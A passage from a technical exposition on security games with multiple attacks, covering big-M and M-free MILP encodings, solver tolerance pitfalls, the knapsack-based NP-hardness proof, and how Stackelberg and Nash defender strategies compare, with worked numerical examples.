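**Targets 1 and 2.** The defender gets $-12 + 2c_1 + c_2$. The attacker must value target 2 at least as much as target 3, so $4 - 2c_2 \ge 3 - 2c_3$, or $c_2 \le 0.5 + c_3$. Coverage raises the defender's payoff twice as much at target 1 as at target 2, so she puts the whole guard on target 1. The coverages $(1, 0, 0)$ satisfy the condition and give her −10.

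**Targets 1 and 3.** The defender gets $-3 + 2c_1 + c_3$. Target 3 must be worth at least as much to the attacker as target 2, so $c_2 \ge 0.5 + c_3$. Any coverage of target 3 would require equal extra coverage of target 2, and both would reduce the coverage of target 1. The best choice is therefore $c_3 = 0$ and $c_2 = 0.5$, which leaves $c_1 = 0.5$ and gives the defender −2.

The program in which the attacker attacks targets 2 and 3 has no solution, because target 1 is always worth more to him than either of them.

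The optimum is −2, with these values:

| Target | $a_t$ | $c_t$ | $z_t$ | $u_t$ | Contribution to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | $-2 + 2(0.5) = -1$ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The attacker attacks target 3 but not target 2, and both have a worth of 3, so the threshold must be $\theta = 3$. The defender can carry out the plan by tossing a fair coin each day to decide whether the guard goes to target 1 or target 2.

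The guard spends half of the time on target 2, which nobody attacks. Since $z_2 = 0$, this coverage adds nothing to the objective directly and matters only through the threshold constraint, where it makes target 2 no more attractive than target 3. Diverting the attack from target 2 to target 3 raises the defender's payoff by about 9, while the same coverage at target 1 would have added 1.

### How large $M$ has to be

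*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that a large enough constant exists for linear bilevel problems whose feasible region is closed and bounded, but the theorem doesn't give its value. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) reports an earlier result that deciding whether given constants are correct is co-NP-complete for linear bilevel problems in general, so no efficient test exists unless P = NP. It adds that computing some correct constants may still be easy, even if they are much larger than necessary.

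In the security game, correct constants follow directly from the payoffs. The threshold can always be the $L$-th largest of the $u_t$, and each $u_t$ lies between the attacker's covered and uncovered payoffs at that target. So $\theta$ can stay between

$$\theta_{\min} = \text{the } L\text{-th largest } U_a^c(t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{\max} = \text{the } L\text{-th largest } U_a^u(t).$$

The constraint $u_t \ge \theta - M(1-a_t)$ must have no effect when $a_t = 0$. The worst case is a high threshold and a fully covered target, so $M$ in this constraint must be at least $\theta_{\max} - U_a^c(t)$. The constraint $u_t \le \theta + Ma_t$ must have no effect when $a_t = 1$. The worst case is a low threshold and an uncovered target, so $M$ here must be at least $U_a^u(t) - \theta_{\min}$. For a single attack, the first bound equals the constant that Casorrán and colleagues give for ERASER.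 They leave the case of several attacks to future work.

In the example, the attacker's covered payoffs are 5, 2 and 1 and his uncovered payoffs are 6, 4 and 3. With two attacks, the threshold lies between 2 and 4.

| Target | Constant in $u_t \ge \theta - M(1-a_t)$ | Constant in $u_t \le \theta + Ma_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 - 5 = -1$ | $6 - 2 = 4$ |
| 2 | $4 - 2 = 2$ | $4 - 2 = 2$ |
| 3 | $4 - 1 = 3$ | $3 - 2 = 1$ |

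A negative constant in the first column means that the target is worth more than any possible threshold even when fully covered, so the attacker always strikes it and the defender can fix $a_1 = 1$ before starting the solver. A negative constant in the second column would mean that the attacker never strikes the target, so the defender could fix its attack variable at 0.

If she prefers one constant for all constraints, 4 is large enough here. Chen and colleagues scale all payoffs to between −1 and 1 and restrict the threshold to the same range, so a constant of 2 would always be enough in their program.

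A constant below the safe value can change the answer without any warning. With $M = 2$ throughout, the constraint for target 1 becomes $6 - c_1 \le \theta + 2$, so the threshold $\theta$ is at least 3, and it equals 3 only if the guard always stands at target 1. An attack on target 3 requires a threshold of at most 3, so the guard would always have to be at target 1. But then target 2 would be worth 4 to the attacker, and he would attack it. The attack on targets 1 and 3 is therefore no longer feasible, and the program returns −10 instead of −2.

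The mistake is not visible in the output. A natural test is to look for constraints that should be switched off but hold with equality, and to raise $M$ if there are any. The solution returned with $\theta = 4$ has none, so this test misses the mistake. Pineda and Morales (2018) use a counterexample in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* to show that tuning the constants by trial and error does not guarantee the true optimum of a linear bilevel problem.

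### How $M$ changes the linear relaxation

A larger $M$ weakens the linear relaxation, as it does in ERASER. In the example, the relaxation gives the following bounds on the defender's payoff.

| $M$ | Value of the relaxation | Attack variables $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ | Coverages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | (1, 0, 1), among others | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 10 | −1.45 | (1, 0.05, 0.95) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 100 | −1.045 | (1, 0.005, 0.995) | (1, 0, 0) |
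| 1000 | −1.0045 | (1, 0.0005, 0.9995) | (1, 0, 0) |

From $M = 10$ on, the relaxation puts the guard permanently at target 1 and has the attacker strike mostly targets 1 and 3. At these coverages, target 2 is worth 4 to him and target 3 only 3, so the threshold constraints rule out an attack on only targets 1 and 3 by a margin of 1. With $M = 1000$, setting $a_2 = 0.0005$ loosens the constraint for target 2 by $1000 \times 0.0005 = 0.5$, and the matching drop in $a_3$ loosens the constraint for target 3 by another 0.5, so a threshold of 3.5 satisfies both. Moving this fraction of the attack from target 3 to target 2 lowers the defender's payoff by $9 \times 0.0005 = 0.0045$. In general, a fraction $1/(2M)$ is enough, and the value of the relaxation is $-1 - 9/(2M)$ for every $M$ of at least 9.

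The −1 is also what the defender would get if the attacker struck targets 1 and 3 regardless of the coverages. With a large $M$, the attacker's incentives barely constrain the relaxation.

At $M = 4$ the bound is exact, but some fractional solutions also reach it. One has $a = (1, 0.1, 0.9)$ and coverages $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, so a solver that finds it has to keep searching for an integer solution. With the separate constants from the previous table and $a_1$ fixed at 1, the relaxation again has the value −2, and its only optimal solution is the equilibrium. The solver then needs to solve only one linear program, without branching.

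With $M = 1000$ the solver has to branch. If it sets $a_2 = 0$, the other two attack variables must be 1, and the linear program gives −2. If it sets $a_2 = 1$, the value is −10, so the first branch contains the optimum. Including the initial relaxation, the solver solves three linear programs, the same number as solving one for each of the three attack sets.

### Numerical errors from a very large $M$

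Because a solver works with rounded numbers, it accepts an attack variable as an integer if it is close enough to 0 or 1. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a manual page for the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, gives the default tolerance as $10^{-5}$. In its example, the constraint $x \le 10^6 y$ with $y$ binary is meant to force $x$ to 0 when $y$ is 0, but the solver accepts $y = 0.0000099999$ as zero, which allows $x = 9.999$.

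The three-target game shows how such a leak can hurt the defender. With $M = 10^6$, the relaxation has $a_2 = 0.0000005$ and $a_3 = 0.9999995$. The solver accepts both as whole numbers, so it may stop at this solution and report a payoff of about −1 with the guard always at target 1. A real attacker who sees those coverages strikes targets 1 and 2, leaving the defender with −10. Any $M$ of 50,000 or more makes this possible at the default tolerance. It may not happen in every run, because solvers first simplify the program and may tighten its constants.

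So too large an $M$ can overstate the defender's payoff because of rounding, while too small an $M$ never can. To detect this error, the defender can sort the $u_t$ at the returned coverages, find the $L$ targets the attacker would actually strike, and compare her payoff from those strikes with the one the solver reported.

Gurobi's manual mainly recommends using a smaller constant. In its example, lowering $10^6$ to $10^3$ cuts the leak from 9.999 to 0.01. A stricter tolerance reduces the leak but cannot remove it. When no good constant is available, the manual suggests indicator constraints, which express the condition directly. In the security game, these would be "if $a_t = 1$, then $u_t \ge \theta$" and "if $a_t = 0$, then $u_t \le \theta$". They can give more accurate solutions, but solving often takes longer.

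### An encoding without $M$

The attacker's best response can also be described by a single equation on his total payoff. For any number $\theta$, choose $s_t$ with

$$s_t \ge u_t - \theta, \qquad s_t \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

Then, for any attack on $L$ targets,

$$\sum_t u_t a_t \ \le\ \sum_t (\theta + s_t)\,a_t \ =\ L\theta + \sum_t s_t a_t \ \le\ L\theta + \sum_t s_t .$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on what the attacker can earn. The bound is attained when $\theta$ is the $L$-th largest $u_t$ and $s_t = \max(u_t - \theta, 0)$, because the right-hand side is then the sum of the $L$ largest $u_t$. So an attack is a best response exactly when some $\theta$ and $s_t$ make the two sides equal.

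This follows from strong duality, because the attacker's problem is a linear program and $L\theta + \sum_t s_t$ is the objective of its dual, so the two have the same optimal value. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) proves the same formula for the sum of the $k$ largest numbers in a list and applies it to a machine learning model's errors on its training examples.

The left-hand side contains products of $a_t$ and $c_t$ again, but they are the same products as in the defender's payoff, so the variables $z_t$ can replace them. The equation becomes

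$$\sum_t \big[U_a^u(t)\,a_t - \Delta U_a(t)\,z_t\big] \ =\ L\theta + \sum_t s_t ,$$

and together with the two inequalities on $s_t$ it replaces both threshold constraints. *Benders Subproblem Decomposition for Bilevel Problems with Convex Follower* (2019) uses the same method for problems in which the leader's variables are binary. The products there involve the dual variables, so the method has to assume an upper bound on them, which brings back a constant much like $M$. In the security game the factors $a_t$ and $c_t$ both lie between 0 and 1, and no such constant is necessary.

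At the equilibrium of the three-target game, the attacker earns $5.5 + 3 = 8.5$. With $\theta = 3$ and $s = (2.5, 0, 0)$, the right-hand side of the equation is also $2 \times 3 + 2.5 = 8.5$. If the guard always stands at target 1, an attack on targets 1 and 3 earns $5 + 3 = 8$, but the right-hand side is at least $5 + 4 = 9$. The equation therefore fails by at least 1, the amount the attacker would lose by choosing target 3 instead of target 2.

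### Why this encoding needs the lower bounds on $z_t$

In the program with $M$, the product variable $z_t$ appears only in the defender's payoff, and maximising that payoff keeps $z_t$ as high as possible. In the new equation, a lower $z_t$ also raises the attacker's apparent payoff. Setting $z_t$ below $a_t c_t$ could therefore improve the objective by making a poor attack look like a best response. The bounds $z_t \ge a_t + c_t - 1$ and $z_t \ge 0$ prevent this.

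The lower bounds matter in the three-target game if the attacker gets 3 instead of 5 from striking target 1 when it is guarded. The defender's optimal payoff is still −2. Without the lower bounds, the program allows a solution in which the guard always stands at target 1, the attacker strikes targets 1 and 3, and $z_1$ is two thirds, although the true product is 1. The left-hand side of the equation is then $6 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 3 = 7$. The targets are worth 3, 4 and 3 to the attacker, so the two largest values add up to 7 and the equation holds. The defender's payoff in the program is $-3 + 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx -1.67$, but the attacker would actually strike target 2, and the defender would get −10 at best. With the lower bound, $z_1$ must be 1, so the left-hand side falls to 6 and the solution is infeasible.

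The lower bounds $z_t \ge a_t + c_t - 1$ matter only when there are several attacks. If the only attack is on $t$ and $z_t$ is understated, the defender could lower $c_t$ to $z_t$. The value of $t$ in the equation would then be correct, and her payoff would be the same. With several attacks, the overstated value of one target can offset the low value of another, as it does here.

### Comparing the two encodings

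The encoding without $M$ is slightly larger. It has $4n+3$ constraints and a variable $s_t$ for each target, so a game with 100 targets has 401 variables and 403 constraints.

In the original three-target game, this program's relaxation has the exact value −2, with no constants to choose and no need to fix $a_1$. The fractional solution that weakened the relaxation with $M = 1000$ does not weaken this one. Setting $a_2 = 0.0005$ loosened a constraint by 0.5 in the earlier program because $M$ multiplied $a_2$. Here only the payoffs multiply $a_2$, so the left-hand side rises by 0.0005.

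Removing $M$ does not make the relaxation exact in every game. Suppose there are two targets, one guard and one attack, and the attacker gets 1 from an unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one. The defender gets −10 if the first target is attacked unguarded and 0 if it is attacked guarded. For the second target, she gets −1 if it is unguarded and −0.9 if it is guarded. Her optimal commitment is to cover each target half the time, and the attacker then attacks the second, which gives her −0.95. The encoding without $M$ gives a bound of −0.5. Its relaxation splits the attack evenly and counts the guard as always present when the attack falls on the first target. The threshold constraints with their smallest safe constants (all 1 here) give a looser bound of −0.225.

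## Why the problem is hard and whether easier equilibria can stand in

With one attack, the defender solves one small linear program per target, and ORIGAMI avoids linear programs altogether. With several attacks, the attacker has far more possible responses. Their number alone does not make the problem hard, because the defender also has trillions of assignments and coverages can replace all of them. The attacker's responses allow no such shortcut. To see why, suppose that the threshold $\theta$ is already known.

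### The price of having a target spared

For a known $\theta$, the indifference coverage of target $t$ is

$$x_t = \frac{U_a^u(t) - \theta}{\Delta U_a(t)} .$$

At coverage $x_t$, an attack on $t$ is worth exactly $\theta$ to the attacker. If $x_t$ lies between 0 and 1, the target is contested. The attacker can leave it alone if the defender's coverage is at least $x_t$, and he attacks it if her coverage is lower. If $x_t$ is negative, the target is worth less than $\theta$ to him even when unguarded, so he leaves it alone and she doesn't need to cover it. If $x_t$ is above 1, he attacks it whatever she does.

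Partial protection deters nobody. If $x_t = 0.5$, a coverage of 0.49 leaves the attack certain, and another 0.01 can prevent it. The defender therefore has to choose a set $P$ of $n-L$ targets that she wants the attacker to spare, pay the full price for each, and spend what remains on the targets he strikes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{t\notin P}\big(U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)\big)\\
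\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{t\in P}\max(x_t,0) + \sum_{t\notin P} c_t \le K, \qquad 0 \le c_t \le \min(x_t,1)\ \text{ for } t\notin P .
\end{aligned}
$$

Once the defender has chosen $P$, the rest is easy. She gives the remaining coverage to the attacked target with the largest $\Delta U_d(t)$ until that target reaches its limit, then to the next. In the three-target game solved in the previous section, $\theta = 3$ gives $x = (3, 0.5, 0)$. The attacker always strikes target 1, and the defender uses half a guard to keep him from attacking target 2.

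The hard part is choosing $P$. In the simplest case, a guard on an attacked target does not reduce the defender's loss, so $U_d^c(t) = U_d^u(t) = -v_t$. She wants the spared targets to have the largest possible total $v_t$ while their $x_t$ add up to at most $K$. This is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. It asks for the most valuable selection of items that fits into a bag of limited capacity, as in the earlier example with three guard posts and a budget of 8.

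### Turning a knapsack problem into a security game

So far, this shows only that the defender's problem resembles a knapsack problem. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) proved in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that computing her optimal commitment is NP-hard, by turning any knapsack problem into a security game.

Suppose there are $k$ items with positive weights $w_i$ and values $v_i$, the bag holds a total weight of 1, and the question is whether some selection that fits is worth at least $V$. The game has one guard, $k$ attacks and $2k$ targets:

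| Targets | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, guarded or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each item $i$ | $w_i$ | $w_i - 1$ | $-v_i$ |
| $k$ dummies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's payoff from attacking item target $i$ is $w_i - c_i$, so at $\theta = 0$ the target's indifference coverage equals its weight $w_i$. The defender's payoff is minus the total value of the item targets he attacks. She can reach $V - \sum_i v_i$ if and only if the answer to the knapsack question is yes.

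Suppose first that a selection $S$ fits and is worth at least $V$. The defender covers each target $i$ in $S$ with probability $w_i$, which uses at most one guard. These targets are then worth 0 to the attacker, while the item targets outside $S$ are worth more than 0. He attacks all the item targets outside $S$ and, because ties go to the defender, uses his remaining attacks on dummies. She loses only the value of the items outside $S$.

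Suppose that some commitment gives the defender at least $V - \sum_i v_i$, and let $S$ be the set of item targets that the attacker spares. If $S$ is empty, then $V$ is at most 0 and the empty bag is a solution. Otherwise he strikes at most $k-1$ item targets, so he uses at least one of his $k$ attacks on a dummy. Every spared target is then worth at most 0 to him, which requires $c_i \ge w_i$. The coverages add up to at most 1, so the weights in $S$ do too, and the items in $S$ have total value at least $V$.

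For three items with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and values 6, 5 and 4, the game has six targets, one guard and three attacks. The values add up to 15.

| Items spared | Coverage needed | Value saved | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 11 | −4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 9 | −6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.2 | 15 | Exceeds one guard |

The best commitment covers target 1 half the time and target 2 with probability 0.4. The attacker strikes target 3 and two dummies, and the defender gets −4.

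The shortcut of protecting the targets with the highest value per unit of coverage first can fail. Target 3 ranks first (about 13.3), then target 2 (12.5) and target 1 (12). Covering targets 3 and 2 leaves only 0.3 of the guard, but target 1 needs 0.5, so the defender's payoff is −6. Putting the remaining 0.3 on target 1 does not help, because the target is still worth 0.2 to the attacker and he strikes it.

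The construction breaks the rule that both payoff differences are positive. Korzhyk notes that a tiny change to the defender's payoffs fixes this. If the values are whole numbers and a guard reduces her loss by 0.5 at each attacked target, one guard can add at most 0.5 to her total, which is too little to change the answer from no to yes. The attacker also needs a small penalty at guarded dummies.

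Clanin and Bhattacharya reuse the construction for a defender who can also alter the attacker's payoffs, for example by making a target look more valuable than it is. Suppose she can set each payoff to one of two values and then commits to a strategy. Finding her best choice is NP-hard with several attacks, because the original problem is the special case where the two values are equal.

### What "weakly" hard means

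Korzhyk calls the problem weakly NP-hard, because the proof depends on numbers with many digits. A simple table solves the knapsack problem when the numbers are small. Multiply the weights by 10, so that they are 5, 4 and 3 and the bag holds 10. Then compute the best value for each capacity, adding one item at a time:

| Items allowed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
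| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

Each entry depends on two earlier ones. With capacity 7 and all three items available, we either leave out item 3, for a value of 6, or include it and fill the remaining 4 units as well as possible, for $4 + 5 = 9$.

The table has one column per unit of capacity. If the weights had 20 decimal places instead of one, the table would need $10^{20}$ columns, although the input would be only a few dozen digits longer. Such an algorithm is called pseudopolynomial because its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in the number of digits. A strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small.

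Korzhyk reports a pseudopolynomial algorithm for games in which guards do not change the defender's losses, but does not describe it. One can be built as follows. Covering an attacked target does not help the defender, so every attacked target can go unguarded, and $\theta$ can equal the lowest uncovered payoff among them. This leaves at most $n$ candidates for $\theta$. For each candidate, a table can record the least coverage needed to save each number of targets with each total value. If the losses are whole numbers, the running time grows with $n^3$ times their sum.

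The argument fails when guards reduce losses, because the defender may cover attacked targets. Covering a target lowers its value to the attacker, so $\theta$ need not be one of the payoffs. In the single-attack game solved by hand, $\theta$ was 10, while the uncovered payoffs were 30, 20 and 5. Korzhyk gives no pseudopolynomial algorithm for this general case.

### A fixed number of attacks

In the reduction, the number of attacks grows with the number of items and is always half the number of targets. If $L$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the problem is no longer hard in this sense. For each set $S$ of $L$ targets, the defender solves one linear program in her coverages and $\theta$:

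$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{t\in S}\big(U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & u_t \ge \theta \ \text{ for } t\in S, \qquad u_t \le \theta \ \text{ for } t\notin S,\\
& \sum_t c_t \le K, \qquad 0\le c_t\le 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

There are $\binom{n}{L}$ such programs, at most $n^L$, and each has $n+1$ variables, so the total time is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $L$.

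The exponent matters in practice, however, as the number of linear programs shows:

| Targets | $L = 2$ | $L = 3$ | $L = 5$ | $L = n/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 | 184,756 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 2,118,760 | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 | $1.0 \times 10^{29}$ |

The problem is easy with two attacks at any of these sizes. Five attacks on 100 targets already require a method that avoids solving most of the programs, which is the purpose of the MILP. Attacking all but a few targets gives the same number of programs as attacking that same small number, because each choice of targets to attack corresponds to one choice of targets to spare.

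### Minimising the attacker's payoff

A defender who cannot afford the exact answer might settle for an equilibrium that is easier to compute. The minimax strategy, which holds the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, is the first candidate. It is optimal for a single attack, and one linear program finds it for any number of attacks. The formula for the sum of the $L$ largest values, which gave the encoding without $M$, turns it into

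$$\text{minimise}\ \ L\theta + \sum_t s_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t \ge u_t - \theta, \quad s_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t c_t \le K, \quad 0\le c_t\le 1 .$$

In a zero-sum game, this is also the defender's optimal commitment. Several attacks therefore make the problem hard only when the two players value the targets differently, but schedules make it hard even in zero-sum games.

In other games the minimax strategy can be a poor choice. Korzhyk's example has two targets, two attacks and one guard, so the attacker hits both targets whatever the defender does. She should put the guard where it reduces her own loss most, but the minimax strategy puts it where it reduces the attacker's payoff most. Suppose the attacker gains 10 at target 1 and 4 at target 2 if they are unguarded, the defender loses 2 and 9 respectively, and both get 0 at a guarded target. The minimax strategy guards target 1,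 which gives her −9, while guarding target 2 would give her −2.

In the knapsack game, the minimax criterion does little to narrow the defender's choice. Any coverages that spend the whole guard on the three item targets, without exceeding their weights, leave the attacker with a total of 0.2. Coverages of $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ give the defender −4. Coverages of $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$ are equally good by the minimax criterion, but they leave all three targets worth slightly more than 0 to the attacker, and the defender gets −15.

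### How to find a Nash equilibrium

The second candidate is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both sides move at the same time. Let $\alpha_t$ be the probability that the attacker strikes target $t$, with a total of $L$. A guard at $t$ is then worth $\alpha_t\,\Delta U_d(t)$ to the defender. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when there are two thresholds, $\theta$ for the attacker and $\varphi$ for the defender, such that:

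- the attacker always strikes targets worth more than $\theta$ and never strikes targets worth less;
- the defender always guards targets where a guard is worth more than $\varphi$ and never guards targets where it is worth less.

Either player can randomise at targets that exactly meet the threshold. The defender's condition no longer involves deterrence, because she takes the attack probabilities as given and sends guards where they limit the damage most.

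Korzhyk's algorithm starts from a game without guards, in which the attacker strikes the $L$ most valuable targets. It then adds guards gradually, in fractions, adjusting both strategies to keep them in equilibrium. His example has four targets, three guards and two attacks.

| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, unguarded | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker, guarded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
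| $\Delta U_d(t)$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

Without guards, the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2. A guard is worth 1 at target 1 and 2 at target 2, so the defender covers target 2 first. At a coverage of one third, target 2 is worth 3 to the attacker, the same as target 3. If she covered it any further, he would switch entirely from target 2 to target 3, and she would be guarding a target he no longer attacks.

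The algorithm therefore holds the coverages still and shifts attack probability from target 2 to target 3, until a guard is worth the same at both. This happens at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, where the guard is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. Now coverage can rise at targets 2 and 3 together, until both are worth 2 and target 4 becomes equally attractive. The run continues in this way, alternating between the two players:

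| Guards in use | Coverages | Attack probabilities after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 0.33 | (0, 1/3, 0, 0) | (1, 3/5, 2/5, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6) |
| 1.6 | (3/5, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | (6/11, 3/11, 2/11, 1) |
| 2.47 | (4/5, 1, 2/3, 0) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 1) |
| 2.97 | (4/5, 1, 2/3, 1/2) | (3/10, 1, 1/10, 3/5) |
| 3 | (0.806, 1, 0.677, 0.516) | (3/10, 1, 1/10, 3/5) |

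With one guard, the defender leaves target 1 open even though the attacker is certain to strike it, because guarding it would gain her only 1. Solving for three guards also gives the equilibria for one and two guards.

At any point in the algorithm, each target is in one of seven states, such as untouched, attacked but not yet guarded, or always attacked and always guarded. Every phase before the last moves at least one target to a later state, and no target ever moves back. Each target can move at most six times, so with $n$ targets there are at most $6n$ phases. Finding where a phase ends requires checking each target once, so the total work grows with $n^2$. Korzhyk timed the algorithm on random games with up to 300 targets and between 10 and 70 guards, with as many attacks as guards, and the average running time was always below one second. Writing out the full payoff table would take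 34 billion entries per player for just 20 targets, 10 guards and 10 attacks.

### Choosing among several equilibria

A game may have several Nash equilibria, and two players who aim for different ones can both end up with a poor result. Korzhyk proves that this cannot happen here, because any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker.

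The core of the proof is that no target can differ between two equilibria in both its coverage and its attack probability. Suppose that, at some target, both are lower in the second equilibrium. The target is then worth more to the attacker, yet he strikes it less often, so his threshold $\theta$ must be higher in the second equilibrium. His attacks still add up to $L$, so he strikes some other target more often. That target must meet the higher threshold, so its coverage must have fallen. A guard there is worth more than before, yet the defender covers the target less, so her threshold $\varphi$ has also risen. Her guards still add up to $K$, so some third target has more coverage, and it can meet the higher $\varphi$ only if the attacker also strikes it more often. Applying the first step to this third target, with the two equilibria exchanged, shows that $\theta$ is lower in the second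 equilibrium, a contradiction. The other combinations lead to the same contradiction through the same steps.

The defender's payoff can still vary between equilibria. In a single-attack game from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always guard target 1, which leaves the attacker indifferent between two targets. Her payoff is 1 if he always attacks target 1, but 2/3 if he attacks it two thirds of the time.

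Clanin and Bhattacharya describe what the equilibria look like instead of tracking them as guards arrive. They sort targets into nine groups, according to whether the attack probability is 0, 1 or in between, and whether the coverage is 0, 1 or in between. When both are in between, the equilibrium conditions fix them completely:

$$c_t = \frac{U_a^u(t) - \theta}{\Delta U_a(t)} = x_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\varphi}{\Delta U_d(t)} .$$

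The coverage is again the indifference coverage. In the four-target run, the final threshold is about 0.968, so target 1 has coverage $(5 - 0.968)/5 \approx 0.806$.

If no two targets share a relevant payoff, every equilibrium belongs to one of seven types. In six of them, every target with some coverage also faces some risk of attack. They differ in which of three kinds of borderline target occur:

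- a target that the attacker sometimes strikes and the defender never guards;
- a target that he sometimes strikes and she always guards;
- a target that he always strikes and she sometimes guards.

The first two kinds cannot occur together, which leaves six combinations. An equilibrium with exactly one of the three kinds is part of a continuum of equilibria, and an equilibrium of the remaining three types is unique. The seventh type occurs only when there are more guards than attacks. In it, the defender permanently guards every target the attacker strikes and has guards left over for targets he does not attack.

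To find an equilibrium, Clanin and Bhattacharya try every possible size for three of the groups, calculate the thresholds from formulas and check the result. This takes time proportional to $n^3$, more than Korzhyk's algorithm needs, but the formulas show why an equilibrium has its shape. They also help when the defender can alter the attacker's payoffs. If the players follow a Nash equilibrium and the possible payoffs of different targets do not overlap, a pseudopolynomial algorithm finds the defender's best alteration.

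### Deterrence and damage control

With one attack, an attacker who is indifferent between several targets can always make the defender's SSE coverages a best response by attacking those targets with probabilities proportional to $1/\Delta U_d(t)$, so that a guard is worth the same at each. With $L$ attacks, he can multiply these probabilities by $L$ only if none of the results exceeds 1. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if this condition holds and the SSE coverages are the same for one attack and for $L$, those coverages are also a Nash strategy in the game with $L$ attacks.

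A game with one guard and two attacks shows what happens when it does not work.

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 does the defender great harm, and guarding the target reduces that harm only slightly. If she commits first, she can keep the attacker away from it. Her SSE coverages are $(2/3, 1/6, 1/6)$, which make every target worth 5/3 to him. He breaks the tie in her favour by attacking targets 2 and 3, which gives her −5.

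If the attacker had a single attack, the defender's SSE coverages would be the same, and his equilibrium probabilities would be $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. He cannot double these for two attacks, because he would have to strike target 1 with probability 1.2. Even if he strikes it with probability 1, a guard there is worth only 1 to the defender. One of the other two targets always faces an attack with probability at least one half, so a guard there is worth at least 1.5. In the unique Nash equilibrium, she therefore leaves target 1 unguarded and guards targets 2 and 3 with probability one half each. He strikes target 1 every time and each of the others half the time, and she gets −12.5.

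The gap depends on who is watching:

| Coverages | The attacker observes them | The attacker plays his Nash strategy |
|---|---|---|
| SSE: (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | −5 | −12.83 |
| Nash: (0, 1/2, 1/2) | −12.5 | −12.5 |

A defender who uses the Nash coverages gives up 7.5 points if the attacker observes her strategy, while one who uses the SSE coverages gives up a third of a point if he does not. Of these two strategies, the SSE coverages therefore give the higher expected payoff when the chance of being observed exceeds about 4 percent.

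Korzhyk and colleagues show with further one-guard games that no general rule connects the strategies for one and two attacks:

| Game | One attack, SSE and Nash | Two attacks, SSE | Two attacks, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical targets | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Two targets, both hit by two attacks | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| The game above | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
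| The game solved in the previous section | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A fifth game | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (0, 3/4, 1/4) |

In the fourth game, the Nash coverages give the defender −10 if she commits to them, against −2 for the best commitment.

### How often the two strategies differ

To find out whether such games are rare, Korzhyk and colleagues varied the number of guards, the number of attacks and the schedules that guards could follow, and generated 1,000 random games for each combination. Each game had 10 targets and random whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. For each game they computed an SSE strategy with DOBSS, then used a linear program to look for any attacker strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it.

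| Attacks | How often the SSE strategy belonged to no Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1, one target per guard | Never, as the theory predicts |
| 1, two or three targets per guard | Generally in fewer than 6 percent of games, falling to none with many schedules |
| 2 or 3 | In many games, across a wide range of settings |

The frequency rose most sharply between one attack and two. It must eventually fall again, because an attacker with as many attacks as targets can only attack all of them, and the defender's problem is then the same in both models.

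A game counts as a mismatch whether the wrong strategy loses the defender a hundredth of a point or most of her payoff, so these frequencies don't measure how much she loses. The test also checks only one SSE strategy per game, so when a game has several, another might have passed.

### When a defender would still choose Nash

The Nash strategy suits a defender whose attacker cannot learn her coverage probabilities. Coverage then cannot deter the attacker, so guards should go where they limit the damage.

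A defender may also use the Nash coverages because the game is too large to solve exactly. If she commits to them, she gets at least her Nash payoff. The coverages and the attacker's best response to them are a feasible solution of the MILP, so a solver can start its search there. The fourth game above shows that this starting point can be far from the optimum.

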